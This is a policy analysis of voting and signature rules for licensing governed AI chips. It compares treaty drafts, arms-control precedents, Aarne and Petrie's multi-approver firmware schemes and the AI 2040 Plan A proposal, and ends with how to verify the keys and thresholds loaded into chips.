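*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is the proposal closest to usage licensing, but it has the least detail about voting. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to halt very large training runs. One of the controls is offline licensing, in which a central authority (a national regulator or a treaty body) sets computation quotas and issues time-limited licenses. The members of a treaty body would need a way to make decisions, but the paper's account of licensing doesn't set one out.

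License renewals could be automatic in normal times, but the agency could refuse one if the chip had moved to a prohibited jurisdiction, had links to a barred user or had come under new export controls. The last ground would return part of the decision to the exporting state, because a change in US export law could then stop a chip without any vote at the agency.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like current methods, would cause human extinction. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) would have seats on the Executive Council, and the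 treaty's parties would elect the other ten members. Each member would have one vote. Most decisions would take a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the agency's head, the Director-General, would take two thirds.

The draft gives the permanent members no veto. With all 15 members voting, it takes eight votes to pass or block a decision, so the five permanent members couldn't block one on their own. To block the appointment of a Director-General, they would need one other member's vote.

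The agency would review training runs rather than license chips. States would have to report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and larger runs would be illegal. A reported run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. A governed chip, by contrast, stops if it receives no approval.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, published a reworked version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It replaces the 15-member council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that the council decides by unanimous consensus and that either member can veto the technical body that does the daily work. American and Chinese inspectors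 at the site must both approve a reported training run before it can start, which in the terms used for chips is a 2-of-2 rule with the two governments as approvers.

The agreement's closest equivalent to a usage license is "remote deactivation", which would let the council disable chips whose compliance it can't verify. If that counts as one of the "proactive" decisions that need consensus, the United States could veto the disabling of its own chips. If the same rule required both governments to sign each usage license renewal, either could instead stop the other's chips by not signing.

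| Proposal | Who decides | Votes needed | What happens without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Button | A national regulator or a treaty body | Not set out for licenses | The chip stops |
| If Anyone Builds It | An agency under a 15-state council | Usually a simple majority of the council | The training run may start after 30 days |
| MIRI | The United States and China | Both | The training run may not start |

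### Secretariat or board

An international agency could vote in one of two ways. A secretariat of permanent staff could apply fixed criteria and sign whenever an owner meets them, or a board of member states could vote on each case.

A secretariat might renew a license if the owner has declared all its chips, inspectors have visited in the past six months and no chips are missing. The staff would have little discretion, so the power would lie with whoever writes the criteria. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the Director-General would propose technical rules and the council would accept or reject them by majority vote. The criteria also have to be ones that staff can check. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Outsiders could probably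 verify a count of chips, but not whether the owner can be trusted.

Power over the secretariat also comes from hiring and firing its head. In the 15-member council, six members could block a Director-General's recall. In MIRI's version, one of the two could block it alone, at least until the four-year term ended, though either could still veto the Director-General's decisions.

If a board of governments decides how the agency votes, its delegates will usually follow instructions from home. The agency's signature then shows that enough governments agreed, and some of them may already have a vote elsewhere in the scheme. If the exporting state has its own vote, can direct the vendor's, and leads a bloc with a majority on the agency's board, it controls three of the four votes and can license any chip under a 3-of-4 rule. The hosting state could similarly gain control of the agency's vote if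 its allies held the majority.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses both staff and a board to handle violations. Under Article XII of its Statute, inspectors report violations to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, and the Board takes up the matter with the state. A licensing agency could likewise let staff handle routine renewals and send disputed ones to its board.

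An international agency would have to decide who holds its signing key. If the key sits on the secretariat's computers, the staff can sign a license that the board has refused, and the chip will accept it. The agency could instead split the key among the board members, so that signing takes, say, eight of 15. The staff then can't act alone, but eight governments have to take part in every batch of renewals. With 20 data centers on weekly licenses, that means 1,040 batches a year.

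### What three treaties would do with a renewal

Older treaties differ most in what happens when members stay silent. Their voting rules mostly cover inspections, so applying them to chip licenses is hypothetical.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspect site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members, a three-quarters majority, vote within 12 hours to stop it. They can do so only if they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The state that made the request and the state facing inspection don't take part in the vote.

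If a licensing council copied this rule for renewals, an owner would keep its license unless 31 of the 41 members voted to refuse, so 11 friendly, undecided or absent members could save it. The original rule made inspections hard to block, but this version would make it hard to take chips out of use. To keep the original purpose, the council could let any member challenge a renewal and end the license unless 31 members voted to continue it, though 11 members could then shut down a data center by staying away.

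No state demanded a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years, probably in part because doing so means publicly accusing another government. License renewals would come up for a vote on a fixed schedule, without anyone having to make an accusation.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear test explosions. Under Article IV, those who want an inspection must win at least 30 yes votes from the 51-member Executive Council within 96 hours of the request. Abstaining or not turning up has the same effect as voting no. If license renewals followed the same rule, 22 members could stop a chip by not voting yes.

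Once an inspection has started, the inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the treaty lets them continue unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end the inspection. A licensing council could likewise require 30 votes to grant a first license and 26 to refuse a renewal. Licenses would then be harder to get than to keep, and no chip would stop working merely because delegates failed to attend.

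The IAEA's Board has 35 members and, under Article VI of the Statute, decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting, as long as two thirds of the members attend. Abstentions count for neither side. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. If two of the 19 had abstained, the resolution would still have passed by 17 to three. But 17 votes would not have been enough to approve a license for a chip that required signatures from 18 of the 35 members.

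| Rule applied to renewal | Members | Chips stop if | Whom a silent member helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention, challenge inspection | 41 | 31 vote to refuse | The owner |
| Test-ban treaty, approving an inspection | 51 | Fewer than 30 vote to renew | Those who want to refuse |
| Test-ban treaty, continuing an inspection | 51 | 26 vote to refuse | The owner |
| IAEA Board, most decisions | 35 | Yes votes don't outnumber no votes | Neither side |

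Only the 30-of-51 rule could run on the chip, because a chip can count only signatures in favor. Under the other three rules, the secretariat would have to count the votes after the deadline and sign on the council's behalf, so states that wanted the more forgiving rules would have to trust the secretariat.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

UN sanctions on Iran show how an arrangement works when it ends unless a body votes to continue it. Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted in 2015, lifted earlier sanctions as part of a deal that limited Iran's nuclear program. It also let any state in the deal notify the Council that another party was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions off. If it didn't, they came back, a process diplomats call "snapback".

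A Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Permanent members can normally veto new sanctions on a friendly country. Under snapback, a veto instead restored sanctions, because it blocked the resolution needed to keep them lifted. Any permanent member in the deal could therefore restore them alone by giving notice and then vetoing that resolution.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 to bring back UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions off got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so it would have failed even if nobody had a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China said the move had no legal force.

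If every renewal needed the signatures of certain states, usage licenses would work like a monthly version of the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, with two differences. The three European governments that triggered the snapback had to accuse Iran openly and wait 30 days, whereas an approver could fail to sign and blame its network. Sanctions also depend on governments to enforce them, so Russia and China could refuse to recognize the return of the old ones. The chips would stop even if governments disputed the legal argument.

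An agency could use the notice period without letting members veto every renewal. Its secretariat would renew licenses automatically until a listed state filed a formal objection to one. That license would then end in 30 days unless the council voted to continue it. If continuing a license required a simple majority of the council's 15 members, the objecting state would need seven other members to vote with it or abstain. If it required consensus, the objecting state could end the license alone.

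The treaty would also have to say who can object. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the Iran deal. Nearly all the other Council members said it had lost that right, and the Council didn't act. A chip can't settle such a dispute, because it can only check signatures against the public keys it stores. If every approver had to sign, a state that left a licensing treaty could still block renewals until someone removed its key from the chips, and it might be able to veto that update too.

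### What a neutral signature adds

Suppose the vendor has no vote and a license needs two of three signatures, from the exporting state, the hosting state and the agency. If the two states disagree, the agency decides. The hosting state then can't lose its chips just because it quarrels with the exporting state, and the exporting state has some assurance that the hosting state can't license its chips on its own. For both states, this is better than either of them holding the only vote.

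Third countries gain much less, because the exporting and hosting states can approve a license without the agency. They gain nothing when the chips are in the exporter's own country. For a data center in Virginia, the United States is both the exporting and the hosting state, so it has two of the three votes and can approve the license alone. Restoring the vendor's vote under a 3-of-4 rule doesn't help, since Nvidia would probably sign too.

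The agency could check the exporter's own chips only if every license required its signature and at least one other. A valid license in Virginia would then show foreign governments that the agency had agreed, which would be evidence of independent approval if the United States didn't control the agency. In return, the United States would have to let the agency stop chips on American soil. Most of the arguments against an agency are more serious if its signature is compulsory.

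Licensing would also give the agency more leverage than the IAEA has. If a state refuses to let inspectors in, the IAEA's Board can report it to the Security Council, where a permanent member may veto action against it. A licensing agency could decline to renew the site's licenses until inspectors got in. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and daily or weekly licenses would help enforce such a deadline.

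### Deadlock and delay

Voting rules that require unanimity tend to produce deadlock. UN climate negotiators can't vote on contentious issues, largely because of efforts by Saudi Arabia and other oil producers, according to The Energy Mix. They must reach consensus instead, which in effect gives every country a veto.

When climate talks deadlock, the existing arrangements continue, but if an agency's board had to approve each renewal of a chip license, a deadlock would shut down the chips. Under MIRI's agreement, a rule stays in place unless there is consensus to change it. An agency could treat licenses the same way and renew them unless the board agreed to stop, but then a deadlocked board couldn't stop an owner who cheats. The treaty's negotiators would therefore have to choose whether a deadlock shuts down honest owners or lets cheaters continue.

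Both treaty drafts have a partial remedy for emergencies. The Director-General can change certain technical limits at once, such as the size of training run that states must prohibit, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If an agency used the same rule to suspend licenses, a chip would still run until its current license expired. With weekly licenses, a 30-day suspension would keep a chip off for 23 to 30 days. With 30-day licenses, a suspension that began just after a renewal would lapse almost as soon as the chip stopped. Under MIRI's consensus rule, the United States or China could also let any suspension of its own chips lapse by refusing to confirm it.

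The 12-hour deadline in the chemical convention suggests that boards can act fast when a treaty requires it, but they can't do so every week. The IAEA's Board usually meets about five times a year. If a licensing board voted only that often, its licenses would have to last ten weeks or more, and an owner caught breaking the rules just after a renewal could keep running its chips for that long. Weekly licenses would need a secretariat that can renew them without a vote.

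### Capture

Governments could capture an agency through its board seats, staff or budget. The IAEA's Board has 35 seats, and the outgoing Board fills 13 of them each year, mainly with the states most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would reserve seats for the main chip-making states, which would already vote separately as exporters.

The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote on a challenge inspection. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires a majority of the council for such inspections, and its inspection article has no similar exclusion. A licensing agency could follow the convention by barring the exporting and hosting states from its board's vote on any license that they sign separately. They could still lobby their allies, but they wouldn't get a second vote on the license.

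The agency's budget is harder to protect. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, all parties would contribute on a scale based on the UN's. Under MIRI's agreement, only council members would pay, so the agency would initially depend on the United States and China for its regular funds. If either stopped paying, the agency would have fewer inspectors, and its approval would give everyone else less assurance.

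### No territory and no factories

An international agency would have to keep its signing key in some country, whose government could raid the building or cut its connections. It could spread the risk by splitting the key among offices on several continents. It would still rely on states to admit its inspectors, and on the vendor for records, firmware fixes and new chips.

The agency would also have to confirm that new chips contain the required controls. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates readiness for this task as "low", the grade it uses for measures that have no working prototype.

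Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is a special difficulty because most governments don't recognize it as a state. MIRI's agreement cites the way Taiwan handles nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar arrangement for chips would bring TSMC's factories under the chip agency's rules without giving Taiwan a vote on them.

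### States that don't want to be outvoted

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that halting dangerous AI work would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority". The United States opposed a global regulatory body when the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The US representative, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. France called for an international framework, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cooperation across borders. None of the speakers was reported as proposing an agency that could switch off chips, so even the governments more open to international regulation may object when they see the details.

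Powerful states have stayed out of schemes milder than an international licensing board. The United States and China signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it can't take effect until they and several other states do. The treaty's council could only send inspectors, whereas a licensing board could halt a large part of a country's AI industry. Under the majority rule in the If Anyone Builds It draft, eight states could do this even if the United States and China both objected.

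MIRI's two-member council of the United States and China looks like an attempt to solve this. MIRI writes that decision-making power should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", and that major powers will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. The council decides by consensus, so neither member can be outvoted, and it can add members later. But an agency run this way is no longer a third party. Its approval would show the rest of the world only that both countries had agreed, or that neither had objected.

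## Votes shared between rival major states

Two rival governments could share control of governed chips without an intermediary agency if the chips accepted only what both had signed. Aarne and Petrie worked out the most detailed version, for chips with guarantee processors, which they call flexHEGs. Their main scheme shares votes on the rules, which are less dangerous to share with a rival than votes on licenses.

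### Every approver signs, and every version expires

The approvers in Aarne and Petrie's scheme are a few major states or groups of states, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor when the device is assembled. The scheme works as follows:

- Every approver must sign each new version of the firmware, which contains the ruleset. One refusal blocks it.
- Each version states its own lifetime, for example three months. A clock on the device keeps count, and when the time runs out the device locks, or falls back to a baseline ruleset if it has one.
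- Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current version.

The first versions of the rules might last only a month, so that the approvers could fix flaws quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began to change so fast that rules became outdated within a few months.

Aarne and Petrie also considered letting owners update when they liked. Owners would prove which version their chips were running, and governments would retaliate against anyone who fell behind. But if chips can return to an older version, a state could prove that it had installed the new rules and then secretly go back to the old ones. If chips can't go back, a state could wait until its rivals had installed tighter rules and then be the only one able to break them. With expiry dates, it could wait only until the old version expired.

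Every approver must sign because this makes rules hard to abuse. A rule can pass only if all of them think the risk justifies it, so no group can use the chips to promote its own politics. The arrangement is also hard to leave suddenly. A government that regrets joining can't rewrite the rules on its own chips. It can start making ungoverned chips if it has the factories, but that takes time and gives the others a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie think this could reassure a state that is strong militarily but falling behind in AI, and that might otherwise use its military advantage before losing it.

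The main drawback, as with any unanimous rule, is that the most risk-tolerant approver sets the limit. Suppose three approvers start with no limit on the size of training runs. One wants a limit of 10^26 operations, another 10^27 and the third 10^28. Only the loosest limit can pass, because the third approver will veto anything tighter.

The result reverses if the chips start with strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a major AI incident, governments might ban all large workloads and then add exceptions one at a time. If the three approvers began with a limit of 10^26, the most cautious one could keep it there by refusing to sign anything looser. So the starting ruleset matters as much as the voting rule, and the approvers have to agree on it before voting begins.

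Each extra approver also slows decisions, but a small group leaves most countries with little reason to cooperate. A collective seat would give smaller states a stake, though they would need a rule for deciding how to cast their shared vote. If they couldn't agree, the bloc couldn't sign and the new rules would fail.

### Votes by number

The main alternative is a k-of-n rule with unequal votes, under which a majority or supermajority can change the rules. Aarne and Petrie worry that the other states could then combine against one of them. They might throttle the chips or models that the state relies on, or threaten to do so to make a leading AI developer share its technology. Dividing a state's votes among several independent representatives wouldn't help much, since its government would probably make them vote together.

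A major state would bargain for enough votes to block a decision. Suppose three major states have five votes each and five smaller states have one each, for a total of 20.

| Votes needed to change the rules | Can one major state block alone? | Who can override a major state? | Do the three major states need anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | Nobody | Yes, one smaller state |
| 15 | No | The other two and all five smaller states | No |
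| 11 | No | The other two and one smaller state | No |

A 16-vote threshold works almost the same way as the all-approver scheme. Each major state has a veto, and the five smaller states have a joint veto if all of them refuse. This joint veto is weaker than a collective seat because the major states need to persuade only one of the five. If the five shared one signature and decided by majority, the major states would have to persuade three.

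If the threshold is lowered from 16 to 15, a major state loses its veto only when every other state is against it. A government might accept this, since it can't be sure whether it will be the isolated state or one of those trying to restrain it. Aarne and Petrie make this argument about supermajorities in general, and add that some people would welcome a way to check a single state that had gained too much power. The 11-vote rule is much harder to accept, because a major state would be outvoted whenever its two rivals found one small ally.

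States might also accept being outvoted if existing rules could limit future ones, for instance by forbidding any rule that disadvantages a particular state. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write such a limit precisely enough for a chip to enforce. A "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive, would be easier. The approvers could get the same effect by not forcing updates, because owners would then install only the versions that gave them more freedom. But the approvers would also be unable to repair a faulty rule or respond to a new danger.

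### Holding chips hostage and extending old rules in secret

The all-approver scheme would be dangerous without the power to extend, because a failed negotiation would lock every chip. Any approver could exploit this to extract concessions. But the power to extend creates problems of its own, which depend on how many signatures an extension takes. With three approvers, the options are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can let all the chips lapse | Who can secretly extend old rules |
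|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | All three, by refusing together | Any one |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | Any one | Nobody, unless all three take part |

Suppose states A, B and C hold the votes, and extending the current rules takes two signatures. A and B want C to share the profits of its AI industry. They can't change the rules without C, but they can refuse to extend them. If C doesn't give in by the expiry date, the chips lock everywhere, including in A and B. The threat therefore works best if A and B depend less on governed chips than C does, or have ungoverned chips in reserve.

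A and B might also avoid the damage to themselves by signing an extension and installing it only in their own data centers, letting the licenses on C's chips expire. If the extension worked on any chip, C could restart its chips with one leaked copy, but A and B could prevent this by limiting the extension to listed device numbers. The approvers could reduce the danger by agreeing that an extension must cover every chip.

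Aarne and Petrie note that some people would see this leverage as an advantage, because a group of approvers could use it to demand higher safety standards or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

If one signature is enough to extend a ruleset, nobody's chips can be cut off unless every approver refuses to sign. But suppose the three states learn of a new danger and all sign a stricter ruleset, and C then secretly extends the old one for some of its data centers. Those chips cannot detect that newer rules exist. With 10,000 chips and three-month extensions, C could finish the ten-month training run from the missing-chips example by signing about four extensions.

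If two signatures are required, C needs an accomplice. Chips can also prove to outsiders which version they are running, although C could claim that some of its chips were missing. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in hardware that will not sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

### When one state's chips escape the rules

Suppose C has found a way to run its own chips outside the rules. If every approver has to sign a license extension, C can refuse, and everyone else's chips lock while C's keep running. The others may not know that C can run its chips without a license, because its refusal looks like an ordinary disagreement about the rules.

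Majority extension solves only part of this problem. A and B can keep their chips running, but only under the old rules. To compete with C, they would have to loosen those rules, which requires C's signature. C can refuse and keep them bound by a limit that it has escaped. Under a 2-of-3 rule for changing the ruleset, A and B could lift the limit on their own chips at once, but each state would lose the veto that protects it from the other two in normal times.

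Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a one-sided failure could make shared rulesets unacceptable to many important states. They expect an agreement based on verification to be more stable, because owners would use their chips to prove what they have done, but the chips wouldn't block anything. If one side is caught cheating, the other can abandon the limits immediately.

Their argument rests on a simple model in which two rival blocs can each keep to an agreement that preserves the balance of power, or defect and restart the race. They estimate that a 10% chance of catastrophe in the race could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement if neither values winning more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, and if defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning.

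A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing, then defecting with a 75% chance of winning is worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe. A risk of about 11% brings this down to 1. But if the defecting state could hold its rivals to the old rules long enough to raise its chance of winning to 90%, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 26% to deter it.

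Aarne and Petrie favor a binding ruleset in one case, where breaking the rules for a few hours could do catastrophic damage or win a decisive advantage. The other side would then have no time to respond, so chips that refuse the computation would be safer than chips that report it. In 2025 they didn't find this scenario particularly plausible.

### The veto as a requirement for consent

The approvers could accept the veto instead of designing around it, and Aarne and Petrie offer an argument for doing so. If any major state can let the rules lapse, AI development can continue only while all of them consent, which could be seen as a justified requirement for a technology that might affect everyone's survival. They think the veto would be most feasible if it covered only the chips used for research and development. Chips that run finished models, particularly in critical systems, could use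 a baseline ruleset that prevented their use for research.

Aarne and Petrie themselves raise many of the objections to sharing votes between rival states. A state can use its veto to extract concessions that have nothing to do with safety, and a state that has escaped the rules can use its veto to disable its rivals. Unless research and deployment are kept separate, one government could shut down ordinary services worldwide. That separation depends on a baseline ruleset, which early chips would probably lack.

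The consent would also come from only a few governments. Countries without a seat would have no veto, though AI might affect their survival just as much.

The argument supports a veto over new and larger training runs better than a veto over chips already in use. The latter is a much broader power than withholding consent to a rival's dangerous new project, because it lets a government stop every chip at the end of any quarter, for any reason.

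### Either state may halt the chips

Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), would give the United States and China something close to this broader power. In this scenario, decisive action by the two countries delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor describes the group's aim as a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry builds safeguards. Timewell's summary lists the alternatives the group sketched, which range from sabotaging China to an indefinite halt.

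Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, and was written by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text. Under the plan, chips in data centers would eventually have cryptographic software that let either China or the United States halt their work at any time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the arrangement from the American side. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China.

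A chip that stops without a message from China is in effect a chip that needs a Chinese usage license. Since Washington can already stop American companies' chips by law, this amounts to a 2-of-2 rule. Aarne and Petrie's safeguard of accepting a license from any one major state goes the other way. With only the United States and China as approvers, the two rules compare like this:

| Situation | Either state's license is enough | Both states must agree |
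|---|---|---|
| China suspects an American data center of cheating | It keeps running on American licenses | China can stop it |
| A government wants to punish one of its own companies | The other state could license the company's chips | The government can stop them |
| One state loses its signing key | Chips run on the other's licenses | All chips stop as their licenses run out |
| What a valid license shows a suspicious rival | Nothing, unless the rival signed it | The rival had not withdrawn permission |

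If chips run with a license from either state, the system works only against people whom no major state wants to protect, such as a terrorist group with stolen chips. Letting either state halt the chips also restrains the states themselves, but each has to trust the other with the power to shut down its data centers.

Other countries would have little formal say under Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. A host country such as Mongolia could still cut off the electricity, so in practice the American data centers there would depend on three governments.

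### Coverage, timing and interim measures

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centers that each side's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and gives an expected time of one to two years to develop the technology for monitoring the data centers. Software for halting chips might take longer. Until then, the chips could have cruder kill switches or be easy to stop in some other way.

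Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the preparations are far enough along, because by the project's own assessment many essential systems don't exist yet and core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring is either not started or not on track. The plan's defenders can reply that they don't expect governments to adopt it soon. Astral Codex Ten says serious political interest comes in 2028 or 2029 in the scenario, and recommends low-risk, reversible preparations before then. This answers the objection about timing only if someone does that work.

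Friedman also disputes the claim that the deal would be "trustless", meaning it would hold even if each side expected the other to cheat. The governments would still have to trust each other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Each would also have to trust that its rival wasn't using inspections to spy.

Neither government could halt the 1.5% of chips that remained hidden. If one side had ten million chips, 150,000 would be hidden, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in under three weeks at the speed assumed earlier. By the 2030s, such a run would probably be small compared with the largest legal ones. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a hidden project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage.

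The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of victory in the scenario and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader objected that China might join the deal and cheat anyway, because it would gain from slowing the United States even if its hidden project failed. The objection is fair because the estimate covers only the chance of outright victory.

### What happens before anyone pulls the switch

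The most serious criticism of Plan A is that it provides a way to halt chips but no procedure for deciding when to do so. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, points to an episode the plan sets in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on "continual learning", which would let AI models pick up new abilities while in use. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. More generally, the plan expects the world to ban whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe.

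That resembles a weighted vote in which nobody has counted the votes or set a threshold. According to the critique, governments sign agreements partly to replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable. Before giving its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy, a government would want to know how it could settle a dispute.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thought openness about research, combined with the mutual power to halt, would significantly improve on the present situation, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came up. The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing, because the risk from a rival with the power to halt is more concrete than the diffuse and uncertain risk from uncontrolled AI.

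Aarne and Petrie's scheme would supply part of the missing procedure, but it would have settled the 2031 dispute differently. If both governments had to sign a new rule, China could have refused and the research would have continued. Unlike the signature rule, the power to halt lets the more cautious government press for a ban, though only by threatening enormous damage.

Extension by majority vote wouldn't help the two governments either, because a majority of two is two. If extensions required both signatures, either government could threaten to block the other's use of its chips by refusing to sign. If they required only one, either could secretly extend old rules. A third approver would break the tie, but according to the critique, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to give anyone else the deciding vote.

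### Would the threat keep the peace?

Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction," a reference to nuclear deterrence. If one side halts the other's chips, the other will retaliate in kind, so neither should do so without a very good reason.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence works less well if one country depends on AI chips more than the other. The critique suggests that China could use a shutdown to gain ground if its economy relied on the chips less than the American economy did. China could also hesitate to sign for fear that an unstable American president would trigger a shutdown. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to judge whether an AI project was dangerous from the opinions of experts, who often disagree. Each government might therefore suspect that the other had halted its chips for an unrelated reason.

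Forethought explains that the plan needs such a drastic threat because, if the deal collapsed after years of restraint, the computing power built up in the meantime could fuel a much faster AI race. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI is 99% likely to cause extinction would see little added danger in a faster race. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept progress slow and the risk at 10%, a failed deal could make things much worse. The threat to halt chips is meant to stop either government from breaking the deal and exploiting the stockpile, so the plan looks safest to people who believe the threat would work.

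Other critics object to the monitoring that would inform these decisions. Astral Codex Ten replies that the plan would regulate chip factories, their customers and large data centers much as the United States regulates makers and sellers of addictive medicines. Personal laptops and phones would need no license. These critics worry more about the data centers, where governments could physically tap the computations that AI models perform for their users. If most of the economy ran on those models, tapping them would expose far more than illegal training runs.

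China might also see no need for the deal. The plan assumes that Beijing would sign because it was losing the race. The critique puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but calls it uncertain whether the gap will grow or whether China would consider it decisive. The plan's author accepted that his argument would be weaker if China caught up, but thought the United States might then want the deal more, since the side falling behind generally has the stronger reason to sign. A 2-of-2 rule, however, also requires the leading side's signature.

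## Checking that the chips obey the agreed voting rule

The United States and China could agree on a 2-of-2 rule and still own chips that accept a license with only one signature. A governed chip stores a list of public keys and a number, k, and accepts any license that carries valid signatures from k of those keys. The chip's rule differs from the treaty's if the factory loaded an extra key, if somebody set k too low, or if one government holds two of the signing keys. A mismatch can also arise later, when a new member joins the treaty but the chips keep the old list, or when a vendor uses its control of the firmware to skip the check.

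### Keys and threshold at assembly

Aarne and Petrie propose having one representative of each major bloc on site while the approvers' public keys are put into the guarantee processors, with cameras covering the work. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor at a randomly chosen facility. Customers would get a random selection of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a bad batch.

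Suppose approvers A, B and C have agreed on a 2-of-3 rule. Testers can try every combination of signatures in a few minutes. The chip should accept a license signed by any two approvers and refuse one that carries a single signature, or A's signature twice. But these tests can't rule out a fourth key on the chip's list of approvers' keys, because testers can't sign with a key they don't know about, so they also have to read the list. Public keys aren't secret, so the chip can report its list to anyone, and each approver can look for its own key and for any that nobody can explain. A chip could be built or altered to report a false list, which is one reason to take some chips apart.

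Petrie's 2025 off-switch makes the list easier to check by wiring the keys into the circuit. Chips built from the same design then carry the same keys, so detailed images of a few chips should reveal them. Petrie prefers this to writing the keys into each chip after manufacture, which leaves more room for mistakes and deliberate misconfiguration. But nobody can change wired-in keys afterward.

Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests, including some physical imaging, on about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 bad chips into production, the sample would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one. (Their footnote mislabels this as the chance of including none.) The table gives the same calculation for other batch sizes, along with the time each batch would need for a 10^26-operation training run at the speed assumed earlier.

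| Bad chips | Chance that the sample includes one | Time to complete the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | About 80 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | About 8 years |
| 3,000 | 95% | About 2.6 years |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 10 months |

The sample would almost certainly include a chip from any batch large enough to train a big model quickly. It would be more likely to miss a batch of a few hundred chips, which could still run or adapt an existing model. The figures assume that the tests detect every bad chip in the sample.

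Two rivals that distrust each other's factories could each supply a guarantee processor. Every chip would carry both and would lock if their outputs didn't match, so a secret key in one processor would be useless without the same key in the other. But either rival could then lock the chips by supplying a faulty processor, which would give it a veto the treaty may not have granted. Petrie and Aarne recognize the risk of sabotage, and also describe a version with three processors that vote on what to do when their outputs differ.

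### Separate signatures or one joint signature

Approvers can combine their votes in two ways. With separate signatures, the chip stores all three public keys and checks two signatures on each license, as in Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode. With a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key, and each approver holds a share of the matching signing key. Any two approvers can use their shares to produce a single signature, which looks the same whichever two took part.

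Suppose any two of A, B and C can approve a ruleset. A and C sign one that caps training runs, and B and C secretly sign another without the cap. If the signatures are separate, anyone who has both files can prove that C signed both. Under a 2-of-3 rule, at least one party must have signed both rulesets, because any two pairs share a member. If A, B and C use threshold signatures, the files prove only that at least one of them signed twice, and each can accuse the others.

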